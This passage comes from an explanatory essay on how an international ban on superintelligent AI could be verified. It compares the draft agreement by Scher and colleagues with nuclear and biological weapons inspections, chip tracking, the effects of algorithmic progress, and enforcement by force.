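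The IAEA then wrote a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location at 24 hours' notice and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Inspectors used these powers to find unexplained uranium at three sites in Iran. Baker found no known case of a country building a secret fuel plant or reactor while under the protocol. But joining is voluntary, and the inspectors rely on national intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. Checking is also slow, and according to its report for 2021, the agency was still looking for secret activity in 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted the protocol.

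The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no verification system. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed bad meat. President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would miss violations and expose companies' secrets. A promise not to build ASI would probably be about as unreliable as the Soviet one if nobody could check it.

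### What inspectors would do under the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025. It would set up an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, which could act only if all its members agreed. A technical body below the council would organise inspections. In an emergency, this body's director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

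The ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would allow exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medicine. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data for review, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, since many of those models have public weights that nobody can recall.

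The proposed system for tracking chips closely resembles nuclear bookkeeping. Governments would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a registered facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The register would list each chip's type, location and serial number where it has one, and governments would update it every 90 days. They would need approval to move chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

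Inspectors would have to monitor how chips are used as well as count them, because the same chip can run a chatbot or train its successor. They could measure power use and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared jobs to check that the results match. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so requiring slower cables would be another safeguard. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Chips might eventually be able to monitor their own use, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop a version that could withstand a capable government's attempts to defeat it. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site.

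The limits on research would be the hardest to check. They would cover more efficient ways to train general models and better designs for AI chips, but not specialised work such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI. Inspectors would probably find little evidence of such work.

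If one country suspected another, it could request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to an undeclared site. Inspectors would get access within 24 hours of the council's decision, up to 20 times a year in each country. But because the council must be unanimous, the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft otherwise imitates the Chemical Weapons Convention here, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The veto is a serious flaw in an agreement whose main purpose is to reassure those two countries about each other. They would still have their own spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious, but they would lose the inspection that was supposed to show whether the suspicion was justified.

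An earlier and much shorter draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), leaves most of these questions open. It sets the same ceiling on training but defers the inspection agency to later negotiations.

| | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any AGI or ASI | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any ASI |
| Supervised training | From 10²¹ FLOP, under each country's own rules | From 10²² FLOP, with American and Chinese inspectors on site |
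| Chips | Governments report large concentrations | Governments register them and inspectors monitor their use |
| Research on algorithms | No ban | Restricted |
| Changing the limits | A conference at least once a year | The technical body, subject to a veto |
| Suspected cheating | Governments report it to the UN Security Council | Inspection and sanctions, then sabotage or military force |

Governments could sign Miotti's treaty more easily because it requires less of them at first. But the United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions, so reporting either country to the Council would achieve little.

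### How long a fixed limit would last

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on paper, and perhaps half of that in real training. Sixteen of them, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored site, would therefore do about 16 × 5 × 10¹⁴, or 8 × 10¹⁵, useful operations a second. At that speed:

- 10²² FLOP takes 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks.
- 10²⁴ FLOP takes 125 million seconds, or about four years.

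Scher and colleagues get half these times because they assume less precise arithmetic, which runs twice as fast. Under either assumption, the owner of 16 chips could soon reach the level that requires supervision but would need years to reach the forbidden level.

Training at the frontier takes far more hardware. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which one US Senate bill would require testing, needs about 26,000 H100s for three months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. So with today's methods, a government would struggle to hide a frontier training run.

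Better algorithms would make a training run easier to hide. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, then three years after the parties sign, a run at the 10²⁴ limit could match one that needed 27 times as much compute at signing. The frontier run that needed 26,000 chips would then need about 950, in the range where Scher and colleagues are unsure.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, though the true figure could plausibly be from five to 14 months. An older OpenAI estimate for image recognition was 16 months. In early 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that the improvement had reached about fourfold a year, which is within Ho's range.

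| Compute needed halves every | Improvement in a year | What a fixed limit allows after three years | Time until a 10²² run can do what took 10²⁴ at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 times | 5 times as much | 8.9 years |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 times | 7.8 years |
| 7.6 months | 3 times | 27 times | 4.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 times | 2.8 years |

The last column matters most because it shows how long it would take before anyone could do without permission what the agreement had originally banned outright. Even the slowest rate in the table is too fast for a moratorium meant to last decades.

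The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually cover computers that people have at home. Slowing the research would help more. Even if the restrictions on research worked badly and algorithms still improved by 30 per cent a year, the hundredfold gap between the two limits would last almost 18 years. So the research rules don't have to be perfect to be useful, although inspectors would find them the hardest part of the agreement to check.

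### How chips differ from uranium

| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips | Weights and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | A dozen or so countries can enrich uranium | One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors | Anyone with the skill and enough chips can produce them |
| Visibility | Radiation and traces of dust | Large data centres are obvious from their size and power use, small ones are not | Nothing physical to detect |
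| Civilian use | Mainly power stations, medicine and research | Almost every industry | Almost every industry |
| Copying | Impossible | Impossible without a very advanced factory | Almost free |
| Dangerous amount | A few kilograms | Unknown | One copy |

The supply chain is the best reason to think that governments could control chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, depends on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make, and two or three companies dominate production of the special memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last. Taiwan is also a diplomatic problem, since China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear sites even though Taiwan is not a member of the NPT.

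Compared with nuclear disarmament, the biggest disadvantage for inspectors is that AI models can be copied. A company can hand over a model's weights and keep a copy, which a country can't do with 8 kg of plutonium. Inspectors can only make such copies less useful by controlling the chips needed to run them on a large scale.

Physicists can calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows the equivalent "significant quantity" of training for ASI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their 10²⁴ limit is a guess about how much training is safe, and they set it below the level of today's leading models to leave a margin for error.

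*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) objects more broadly that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that any trained expert can compare with an objective standard, while no such test can show in advance that an AI system will do harm. Attempts to read a model's internal workings are not yet reliable enough to convince experts generally. This objection is strong against a treaty that permits "safe" models and forbids dangerous ones, but weaker against a limit on compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without understanding how a model works.

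Inspectors would have to understand more if existing models could do AI research. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought models were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much, so inspectors could concentrate on stopping new training. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work makes that assumption doubtful, so inspectors might also need to know what people were asking the models to do. The draft warned that such monitoring might become impossible if governments waited too long.

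Baker, who did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI, is cautiously optimistic, though only about rules on training that needs huge numbers of specialised chips. He argues that the problems of checking such rules could be reduced to ones that nuclear inspectors have already solved. Secrecy is one such problem. Under New START, Russian and American inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles through a soft cover that hid their design. For AI, engineers would have to develop a way to confirm what a chip had done without revealing the data or the model. This work was unfinished when he wrote in 2023, and two years later Scher and colleagues were not aware of significant progress.

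His other advice is to set up a limited system soon and strengthen it when politicians are willing. The strongest nuclear inspections all grew out of weaker ones. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the early 1970s, but by 1991 it had agreed to let Americans inspect its long-range missiles. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route, which starts with joint declarations and hotlines, then adds advance notice of large training runs, and only later reaches a ban. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would be one of the first steps. But the IAEA took about 40 years to go from inspecting a few research reactors to searching for secret sites, and it began those searches only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb. Many forecasters expect ASI in much less than 40 years.

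### What happens when someone seems to be cheating

Under the draft agreement, a government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. That member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as an act of aggression.

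Neither the United States nor China seems likely to keep that promise after an attack on its own soil, and both have nuclear weapons. When the United States concluded in 2014 that Russia had tested a missile forbidden by their 1987 treaty, it complained for years and then left the treaty in 2019 rather than bomb the factory. An AI agreement between great powers would probably end the same way, so inspections would mainly give the other side enough warning to respond.

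Force is more plausible against a weaker country. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcing a ban could justify limited military action, or even war if the other country escalated. They call for clear warnings, which would make it less likely that somebody starts a project thinking the threat is a bluff. But warnings don't help a government that has done nothing wrong and can't prove it.

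False alarms could be common even if the evidence were good. Suppose intelligence agencies examine 100 suspicious sites, only one of which hides a forbidden project, and judge each site correctly 95 per cent of the time. They will probably flag the site with the project, but also about five others, so a flagged site has only a 16 per cent chance of hiding the project. If equally accurate inspectors visit a flagged site and independently reach the same conclusion, the chance rises to 78 per cent. It rises less if the inspectors and the agencies rely on the same mistaken informant.

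Both kinds of error happened in Iraq. Inspectors missed its real nuclear programme before 1991. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded because they believed Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was trying again to build a nuclear one. IAEA inspectors had returned by then, reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and asked for a few more months. After the invasion, American search teams found no active weapons programmes. So inspections can correct a false alarm and still fail to prevent a war if a powerful government has already made up its mind.

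A government may also attack before inspectors can examine a site. Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, and the IAEA concluded only in 2011 that it had very likely been a secret reactor. Israel seems to have been right, but if it had been wrong, inspectors would have taken just as long to show it.

The draft agreement makes a hasty attack easier. It treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build ASI, even though the limits are far below any level known to be dangerous. It also lets a member act on "credible evidence" and leaves the council to review the attack afterwards, when the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues defend the explicit threat because they think deterrence depends on it, and a vague threat might well be less effective.

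An early halt would leave time to check a suspicion, as in the earlier example of two states that had both stopped. The agreement could therefore forbid the use of force until inspectors had visited the suspected site or the government had refused to let them in.
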